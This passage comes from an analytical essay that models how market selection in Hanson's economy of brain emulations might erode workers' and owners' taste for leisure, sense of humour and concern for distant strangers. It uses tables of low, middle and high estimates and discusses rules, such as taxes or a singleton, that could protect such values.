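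Clans and firms could have slack too. Hanson expects clans to act as units of finance, so a rich clan could support members whose work doesn't pay. A firm with few competitors can spend some of its profit on things that earn nothing, although low markups would limit this.

### When workers keep their leisure

A worker's leisure survives as long as no rival will sell the same work for less. Suppose one clan gives up its four free hours. Its members then need 20 hours of hardware time to do 12 hours of work, while everyone else needs 24. If pay barely covers the hardware and rest doesn't improve the work, the clan has a lead of $\ln(24/20)$, or 0.18. Starting with 0.1% of the work, it would do about 1% after 24 doublings in the low case, 86% in the middle case and nearly all of it in the high case. Even in the middle case, it would do only 7% of the work after 12 doublings, so most workers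 would keep their free hours for the first year.

The number of competing clans also matters. Suppose they are equally productive and differ only in the free time they insist on, which averages four hours with a standard deviation of 1.5. The least demanding clan can win the work while keeping just under the free time that the second-least demanding clan insists on. That limit would typically be 2.5 hours among ten clans and zero among 1,000. Scanning more people can therefore remove slack even if the average amount of leisure they want stays the same.

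A clan with a better template has slack for a while, just as the devout clan's 30% lead made up for the time it spent praying. But if rivals catch up by 5% per doubling, the lead is gone after about five doublings, and the clan starts to lose work because of its prayers. A temporary lead only delays the loss of a trait. Preserving the trait requires support that spending on it doesn't use up, such as a retired em's capital or a rule that binds every employer.

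A reader of Hanson's reply to Alexander asked why ems would have any time for projects that nobody wants to buy. Hired workers in a crowded trade probably wouldn't have much. The main exception is the template, because the cost of its holidays is spread over so many copies that it adds almost nothing to each. Hanson also expects ems usually to run faster during leisure than at work, so an em could take a week off and return before its colleagues had waited long. The employer would still have to pay for the hardware.

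### What spending costs an owner

Owners lose ground more gradually. Suppose one owner reinvests everything and doubles its wealth whenever the economy doubles. Another earns the same return but steadily spends a fraction $f$ of it on things that earn nothing. The second owner's wealth grows at $(1-f)$ times the first owner's rate, so after $n$ doublings the ratio between their fortunes is

$$\frac{2^{(1-f)n}}{2^n} = 2^{-fn}$$

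At 10%, the ratio is $2^{-1.2}$, or 0.44, after 12 doublings and $2^{-2.4}$, or 0.19, after 24.

| Share of returns spent | Relative share after 12 doublings | Relative share after 24 doublings | Own wealth after 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.85 | ×14 million |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.19 | ×3.2 million |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.016 | ×260,000 |
| 50% | 0.016 | 0.0002 | ×4,100 |
| 100% | 0.0002 | 0.00000006 | ×1 |

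These figures compare the spender with someone who spends nothing. If all owners spent the same fraction, nobody's share would change.

An owner who spends a quarter of its returns ends up with a tiny share of total wealth, but is still 260,000 times richer and can buy far more leisure than before. The smaller share matters when owners bid for something in fixed supply, such as land near a city centre, or use their wealth to gain political influence. It matters much less for hardware, because factories can keep making more.

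In the terms used for hiring, an owner who reinvests everything has an advantage of $f\ln 2$ per doubling over one who spends a fraction $f$ of returns, or 0.069 when $f$ is 10%. That is slightly above the low value for a 10% lead in productivity. An owner who earns an 11% higher return can spend 10% of it and still keep up. Mistaken beliefs can cost as much as spending. Blume and Easley's investor, who misjudged a fair coin, would lose about as much from three or four bets per doubling as from spending 10% of returns.

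Selection therefore favours patience. If owners start out equally rich and spend 20% of their returns on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the wealth-weighted average falls to 18% after 12 doublings and 16% after 24. Hanson expects em culture to stress long-term thinking, but at this pace selection among owners would contribute only a little to that unless they differed much more in patience.

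A patient owner can want leisure as much as anyone. After 24 doublings, the owner who spent 10% has spent or still holds about 3.5 million times its starting wealth, while an owner who waited has 16.8 million times as much and can spend all of it on music. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, discusses the general form of this idea, which Paul Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that people with good values can copy a winning strategy from someone with different values and put the proceeds to better use.

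Carlsmith thinks the assumption may fail in important ways. Some agents might want growth for its own sake and use up resources that anyone else would save. Others might accept cheating, or spend nothing on keeping their values stable. The last difference matters most for an em owner who plans to wait, because long before the era ended, a mind running at typical speed would grow too rigid to compete. The owner could run slowly or have itself archived, but then somebody else would have to manage the money.

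Bostrom suggests that an em could guard against unwanted changes to its values by copying itself before an enhancement and giving the copy the power to undo the enhancement. This protects the em's values only if the copy stays the same, and only against changes the copy can recognise.

### Slack that pays for itself

Some slack may raise output in the long run, and competition would then help to keep it. Alexander's *Studies On Slack* describes an imaginary planet of blind animals that need three separate parts to make an eye. Each part requires 1% more food, and none of them works without the others. Under intense competition, an animal with one part dies out before its descendants can acquire the rest. If competition is weaker, or chance matters more, a few lineages last long enough to complete the eye and then outcompete the blind animals.

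A training course could follow the same pattern. Suppose it lowers a clan's output by 1% for one doubling and 2% for the next, then raises it far above normal. Before the course pays off, the clan's odds fall by about 6% in the middle case and 38% in the high case. Most clans could survive either loss, so selection in the em economy would have to be harsher than in either case to block such an improvement.

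Alexander also describes institutions that relax competition among their members to compete better as a group. Universities give researchers tenure so they can work on problems that take longer than a year. Japanese tariffs gave Toyota time to develop production methods that later beat American ones. Bell Labs and Xerox's research centre, both protected by monopoly profits, produced the transistor and the graphical user interface. But Xerox was not the first company to bring a personal computer to market. If a clan funds unrestricted research and its rivals collect the benefit, it gains no advantage over them, and selection would not preserve its willingness to fund such research.

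The essay's first commenter objected that the hard part is knowing where to look. Real evolution can go in hundreds of thousands of directions, and nearly all of them lead nowhere, however much time an organism has. The commenter thought Bell Labs and Xerox succeeded largely because they aimed their research at their own businesses. If that is right, firms would give ems time for promising projects rather than for whatever the ems felt like doing.

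Even useful free time might shrink once employers studied it. Suppose free time lowers a firm's output by 10% but brings discoveries worth 12% of output. If half of that time produces discoveries worth 11%, a firm that cuts the other half gains 6%, while its rivals gain 2%. In the middle case, its odds would rise about sixfold over 24 doublings. The less productive half would last only if nobody could identify it in advance. Curiosity is therefore safer than the wish to lie on a beach, because it is hard to predict what a curious person will find.

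Reserves work as insurance in a similar way. In another of Alexander's examples, a rare solar flare kills every animal without a magnetic shield, but shielded animals use 1% more energy. Unshielded animals take over between flares, so the next flare kills nearly the whole population. Among ems, keeping no spare capacity might save a clan 1%, the same small advantage as editing out the wish for leisure in the earlier example. In the middle case, most reserves would therefore outlast the era. In the high case, many would disappear, which could leave the economy badly exposed when a disaster came.

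Firms may also misjudge the right amount of slack and survive. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on gwern.net, describes systems in which a slow but reliable outer test, such as bankruptcy, corrects a faster inner process that may be mistaken. Managers can change working hours overnight, but many doublings might pass before bankruptcies show which managers were right. An em firm could therefore give its workers too much or too little leisure for the whole era.

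Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) that human values came from the same Malthusian competition that produced complex life. This is a good reason to doubt that competition always destroys such values. But love of children, for instance, arose among creatures whose lineages needed it to survive, and em lineages would not need it.

### Rules that protect slack

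Bostrom gives three reasons why owners who value leisure, art or friendship might not be able to protect them by spending their own money. More efficient rivals could rob them, openly or through laws written in the rivals' favour. The owners or their descendants could come to want other things. And if a million people want lives that include these things to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for them.

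He doesn't think theft would necessarily end in extinction. If ems can commit permanently to an alliance, some who enjoy leisure might join the side that wins a war over resources and be safe afterwards. He would still prefer to reach that safety without the war.

Any rule has to deal with those who gain by breaking it. The signs of failure in the table are inferences from how each rule would work.

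| Rule | What it must prevent | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on copying | Unregistered copies on hidden hardware | Computing grows faster than the registered population, and wages fall towards hardware cost |
| Tax on copies without free time | Work moving to places that don't collect the tax | Taxed cities lose work, and revenue falls while output rises |
| Agreement among clans | Members secretly working longer, and outsiders undercutting them | Output per reported hour jumps, or a clan outside the agreement wins most new contracts |
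| Single world authority | Outside rivals, and insiders who weaken its rules | One region grows much faster than the rest, or exemptions multiply |

Unlike bans, the taxes that Bostrom favours still allow the most productive uses of whatever they discourage. In the example of the four free hours, a daily tax equal to four hours of hardware would cancel the advantage of a clan that gave up those hours. The difficulty is getting every government to collect the tax. If one city with 1% of the world's work refused, and work moved between cities as it does between clans in the middle case, that city would have nearly half the work after 12 doublings. Other governments might repeal the tax well before then. Bostrom points out that powers that expect to lose a competition may cut back on leisure before anyone overtakes them.

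Whether an agreement among clans to limit hours could succeed depends on why they work long hours. Carlsmith distinguishes races that every participant would rather avoid from conflicts with someone who likes the race. If all clans wanted shorter days but feared being undercut, they would all benefit from an enforceable limit. A clan that loved work for its own sake would have no reason to sign. Employers choosing the most productive people to copy would probably have picked a few who love work this way, so the agreement would need some way to stop their clans from taking work from the others.

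A single world authority, which Bostrom calls a singleton, removes the problem of untaxed cities. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. It could allow experiments and step in later if one threatened its constitution. Bostrom accepts that creating a singleton might raise the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression. Carlsmith adds stagnation and incompetence to the dangers, and he doubts that anyone could foresee every way competition might return inside such a system. For example, officials competing for promotion would pressure one another to give up their free time.

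## A full estimate for three values

A taste for leisure is easy to notice at work and costs the employer money. A sense of humour is harder to notice and is somewhat correlated with social skill. Concern for distant strangers makes no difference to most jobs, but it reduces an owner's wealth when it leads the owner to donate.

Workforce results below are in standard deviations from the human average. Results for owners compare an owner who spends money on the value with an otherwise identical owner who does not. The low case combines assumptions under which values change little, and the high case combines those under which they change a lot.

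### Inputs the three values share

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection intensity when employers choose whom to copy | 5.34 | 5.34 | 5.34 | Borrowed from biology |
| Effective number of templates | 100 | 20 | 5 | Middle borrowed from economics, others assumed |
| Edits that each clan adopts | 0 | 10 | 50 | Assumed |
| Response of growth to productivity ($k$) | 0.5 | 2 | 16 | Middle borrowed from economics, others assumed |
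| Doublings of the economy | 12 | 18 | 24 | Assumed, from Hanson's forecast |

The middle number of templates assumes a few hundred clans that are as unequal in size as consumer brands.

Each edit also moves every value up or down at random by an assumed 0.1 standard deviations, in all clans alike. These random shifts, together with chance in who founds the clans and in ten rounds of retraining, produce a typical error in each of the three values of 0.1 in the low case, 0.4 in the middle case and 0.9 in the high case.

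### Taste for leisure

We can estimate the correlation between a taste for leisure and productivity from research on effort. *Work Effort* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2023) combined studies of how hard and how long people work. Persistence, which some of the studies measured by hours worked or unpaid overtime, correlates at 0.29 with job performance. The high case assumes that a taste for leisure is simply the opposite of persistence, which gives a correlation of −0.29. The middle case assumes about half that.

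The length of the test matters too. Effort and performance correlate at 0.43 over a few hours but at only 0.19 over three months or more. The comparison is rough because many of the shortest studies took place in laboratories. But an employer who tests copies for an afternoon may select against leisure more strongly than one who waits for three months of results. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also note that managers sometimes reward effort even when the results are worse, which would strengthen the selection against leisure.

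Ems who live through their evenings need hardware to run on during that time. Suppose the free time that clans want has a standard deviation of 1.5 hours a day. A clan that wants 1.5 hours less than average has a lead of $\ln(24/22.5)$, or 0.065. If short-lived copies do three quarters of the work, the lead averages only 0.016. The low and middle cases use 0.016, and the high case uses 0.065 because it assumes that long-lived ems do all the work. Multiplying the lead by $k$ gives the selection advantage. In each doubling, the average moves by this advantage times the variance among clans, which is the covariance term in Price's equation.

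| Leisure | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with productivity | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.29 | High measured (for effort), others assumed |
| Average effect of one edit | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | Assumed |
| Advantage of wanting one standard deviation less, per doubling | 0.008 | 0.03 | 1.0 | $k$ as above, cost of free time assumed |
| Share of returns an owner spends on leisure | 1% | 10% | 25% | Assumed |
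| Shift from choosing whom to copy | −0.27 | −0.80 | −1.55 | Calculated |
| Shift from sorting among clans | −0.10 | −0.57 | −3.1 | Calculated |
| Shift from edits | 0 | −0.50 | −2.50 | Calculated |
| **Total for the workforce** | **−0.4** | **−1.9** | **−7.2** | Calculated |
| **Relative wealth of owners who spend on it** | **0.92** | **0.29** | **0.02** | Calculated |

In the middle case, the average em wants leisure less than about 97% of people do. The high total is further out than the most extreme of eight billion people, so it shouldn't be taken literally, but as a sign that the workforce no longer wants leisure at all. In the review that Hanson quotes in his reply, Alexander pictures a spectrum from ems who get leisure, through ems who get none, to an economy without people. The low case is near the start of that spectrum, and the high case is well along it.

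Sorting among clans contributes at most 3.1 standard deviations, because it can't go past the clan that wants leisure least.

### Sense of humour

The evidence on humour is thinner. QIC-WD's *Humor* (2020), a research summary for child-welfare agencies, describes a 2012 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, which found that employees who use humour to cope or to get on with others tend to perform better and work in more cohesive groups. The summary calls the link with performance moderate but gives no coefficient, and notes that nobody has tested whether the humour causes the better performance.

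*Big five personality traits and performance*, a synthesis of more than 50 meta-analyses, gives correlations with job performance of 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.14 for extraversion. Humour probably doesn't correlate with performance more strongly than conscientiousness does, so the high case uses 0.20 and the middle case 0.10.

Employers would have trouble spotting any separate benefit of humour. *How fun are your meetings* reports that in 54 videotaped team meetings, patterns such as a joke, then laughter, then another joke correlated with better team performance immediately and two years later, but the amount of humour or laughter alone did not. The low and middle cases therefore give humour no further advantage once employers have chosen whom to copy. The high case assumes that one standard deviation more humour adds 1% to output. It keeps $k$ at 2 because results are hard to judge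 in close-knit teams.

| Humour | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with productivity | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Assumed, with a measured ceiling |
| Average effect of one edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Assumed |
| Advantage of one standard deviation more, per doubling | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | Gap assumed, $k$ borrowed from economics |
| Share of returns an owner spends on comedy | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | Assumed |
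| Shift from choosing whom to copy | +0.27 | +0.53 | +1.07 | Calculated |
| Shift from sorting among clans | 0 | 0 | +0.46 | Calculated |
| **Total for the workforce** | **+0.3** | **+0.5** | **+1.5** | Calculated |
| **Relative wealth of owners who spend on it** | **1.00** | **0.99** | **0.85** | Calculated |

Ems would probably be somewhat funnier than people are now. With the middle case's chance error of 0.4, there is about a one-in-nine probability that they would be less funny. Edits could also cancel the gain if each of the ten dulled humour by 0.05, the amount by which each leisure edit is assumed to reduce leisure.

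The correlation is less certain for ems, for two reasons. In the meetings study, the link between humour and performance depended on how insecure team members felt about their jobs, and ems are very easy to replace. The 2012 meta-analysis covered only positive humour. Hanson expects em teams under pressure to swear, insult and tease one another, as stressed workers do today, but there was too little research on that kind of humour to include in the meta-analysis.

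### Concern for distant strangers

An accountant's concern for people on another continent doesn't affect the accounts, but it may be correlated with agreeableness, which correlates at 0.10 with job performance. If this concern correlates at 0.3 with agreeableness and has no other link to the job, its correlation with performance is 0.03.

Data on charity give a rough spending share for owners. According to CAF America's *7 Key Takeaways About Generosity in the U.S* (2026), the average American gave 0.9% of income in 2025, and those who gave to charity gave 1.5%. National averages ranged from 0.2% in Japan to 2.8% in Nigeria. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that international affairs received $33 billion, or about 5% of American giving. If individuals divide their gifts as foundations and companies do, the average American spends about 0.05%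 of income on distant strangers.

The low case uses that figure. In the middle case, an owner gives 1.5% and all of it goes to distant strangers. In the high case, the owner gives 10%.

| Concern for distant strangers | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with productivity | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Agreeableness measured, link to it assumed |
| Average effect of one edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Assumed |
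| Selection advantage at work | 0 | 0 | 0 | Assumed |
| Share of returns given away | 0.05% | 1.5% | 10% | Low measured, middle measured for all causes, high assumed |
| **Total for the workforce** | **0** | **+0.2** | **+0.3** | Calculated |
| **Relative wealth of owners who give** | **1.00** | **0.83** | **0.19** | Calculated |

At work, the expected shift is smaller than the chance error. In the middle case, the chance that concern for strangers would fall is more than one in three. In the high case, the founders and the side effects of edits would matter far more than what employers wanted.

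If owners who give start with half of all wealth, they would hold 45% of it by the end of the era in the middle case and 16% in the high case. Strangers could still receive much more than before, because an owner who gave away a tenth of its returns for 24 doublings would end up about three million times richer.

### Which inputs change the answer most

Each row below changes one input from its low value to its high value and leaves the others at their middle values.

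| Input changed | Leisure at work (middle −1.9) | Humour at work (middle +0.5) | Relative wealth of givers (middle 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of growth to productivity | −1.4 to −4.5 | No effect | No effect |
| Number of edits | −1.4 to −3.9 | Chance error 0.3 to 0.8 | No effect |
| Work done by long-lived ems (none to all) | −1.3 to −3.6 | No effect | No effect |
| Correlation with productivity | −1.3 to −2.6 | +0.3 to +1.1 | No effect |
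| Doublings | −1.7 to −2.1 | No effect | 0.88 to 0.78 |
| Effective number of templates | Chance error 0.3 to 0.7 | Chance error 0.3 to 0.7 | No effect |
| Spending share | No effect | No effect | 0.99 to 0.29 |

Market response and edits make the most difference to the estimate for leisure, and both are mostly guesswork. Better measurements of today's workers would narrow the range for the correlation, but the correlation accounts for a smaller part of the uncertainty. Extending the era from 12 to 24 doublings adds only 0.4 standard deviations, because most of the change in the middle case comes from choosing whom to copy and from the edits.

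A responsive market has no effect on humour in the middle case because it multiplies a gap in output that is assumed to be zero. That gap is therefore the first assumption to question for anyone who disagrees about humour. If it were only 1% per standard deviation, a $k$ of 16 would raise humour by almost 3 standard deviations in 18 doublings.

### If an edit can switch the value off

Suppose engineers find an edit that removes the taste for leisure without reducing output. An employer of long-lived ems would no longer need hardware for their free hours, which gives the same lead of 0.18 as in the earlier example. Since any clan could buy the edit, employers could load edited templates overnight instead of waiting for one clan to outgrow the rest. The taste would disappear from long-lived ems regardless of the correlation, the number of templates or the length of the era.

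Templates for short-lived copies might keep it, because their evenings cost so little per copy that even a modest licence fee would make the edit cost more than it saves.

Employers could get some of the edit's benefit without it. Fortune (2016) reported that Americans spend about 34 minutes of the working day not working, half of it eating. Those who admitted to any time not working averaged just over 50 minutes, which implies that about a third admitted to none. Employers could copy those people. An em with a virtual body needn't eat, so the edit would recover at most the other 17 minutes, or about 2% of a 12-hour day.

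Evidence on effort also suggests that editing an em to work harder would raise its productivity less than selecting a hard-working em would. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation between effort and performance of 0.31 when studies compared different people, but only 0.08 when they compared the same person at different times. The second figure rests on three small studies. If it holds up, hard-working people are productive partly because of other qualities, which an em would not gain by being made to work harder.

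A test could wrongly show that switching off humour doesn't harm performance. If an engineer edits one member of a team of ten, the other nine still joke and laugh with each other, and the team may do as well as before. Editing all ten would end these exchanges, which were associated with good performance in the meetings study. Employers would have to test whole teams to discover this, and they would have little reason to look for the edit at all.

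Nobody at work gains from switching off concern for strangers, and owners who share that concern would be unlikely to choose to remove it. It is more likely to disappear as a side effect of another edit, because tests of an accountant's work wouldn't detect the loss.

If someone thinks there is a 30% chance of a free edit for leisure, the estimate should include a 30% chance that long-lived ems lose the taste for leisure entirely and a 70% chance of a shift near −1.9. The estimate should keep these outcomes separate because their average would describe neither.

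### If AI ends the era after three doublings

The choice of whom to copy is made at the start, so its effect remains even if the era is short. After three doublings, the middle estimate for leisure is −0.9 without edits and −1.4 if engineers find all ten edits in the first burst of research. The estimate for humour is still +0.5. By then, an owner who gives away 1.5% has 97% as much wealth as one who gives nothing, and an owner who gives away 10% has 81% as much.

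An early end therefore protects owners' values much better than workers' values. If AI takes the jobs before anyone scans a brain, employers never choose whom to copy, and all these shifts are zero.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | Effect on these estimates | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Counting subjective days as generations | Leisure falls by almost 18,000 standard deviations in 18 months | Any advantage, however tiny, takes over completely |
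| Treating copies as independent founders | With a billion copies, the founding error drops from 0.22 to 0.00003 | Running more copies of the same clans makes the estimate look more certain |
| Reading a value off behaviour at work | Ems who work 12 hours seem not to want leisure | The "value" changes when pay or hours change, though the minds are the same |
| Assuming biological mutation rates | At 4% of a standard deviation per round, no value moves more than 0.7 in 18 rounds | Every value has the same speed limit, whatever engineers do |
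| Adding the same effect twice | Humour gains another 1.4 standard deviations | The workforce ends up more productive than the best available candidate |

Time-use figures illustrate the third mistake. In Overcoming Bias' *Seeking What Work Cuts Stories*, Hanson compared American weekdays with weekends in 2010 to guess what busy ems would give up. People socialised for 33 minutes on an average weekday and 64 at the weekend, when they also spent three times as long on arts and entertainment, though their tastes were the same all week. Long hours can mislead in the other direction, since some people stay late only because they work slowly. Charitable giving can mislead too. CAF America found that 28% of Americans have high trust in charities that work abroad, compared with 60% for local ones, so some people who give nothing to distant strangers may care about them but doubt that the money would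 arrive.

The double counting in the last row is harder to notice. At a correlation of 0.10, and with one standard deviation of performance worth 40% of output, a standard deviation of humour goes with about 4% more output. Employers have already used this correlation to choose the first thousand people, who now differ little in productivity. Keeping only the very best of them would add about 0.1. Counting the 4% again as a fresh advantage in every doubling would give 0.04 × 2 × 18, or 1.4.
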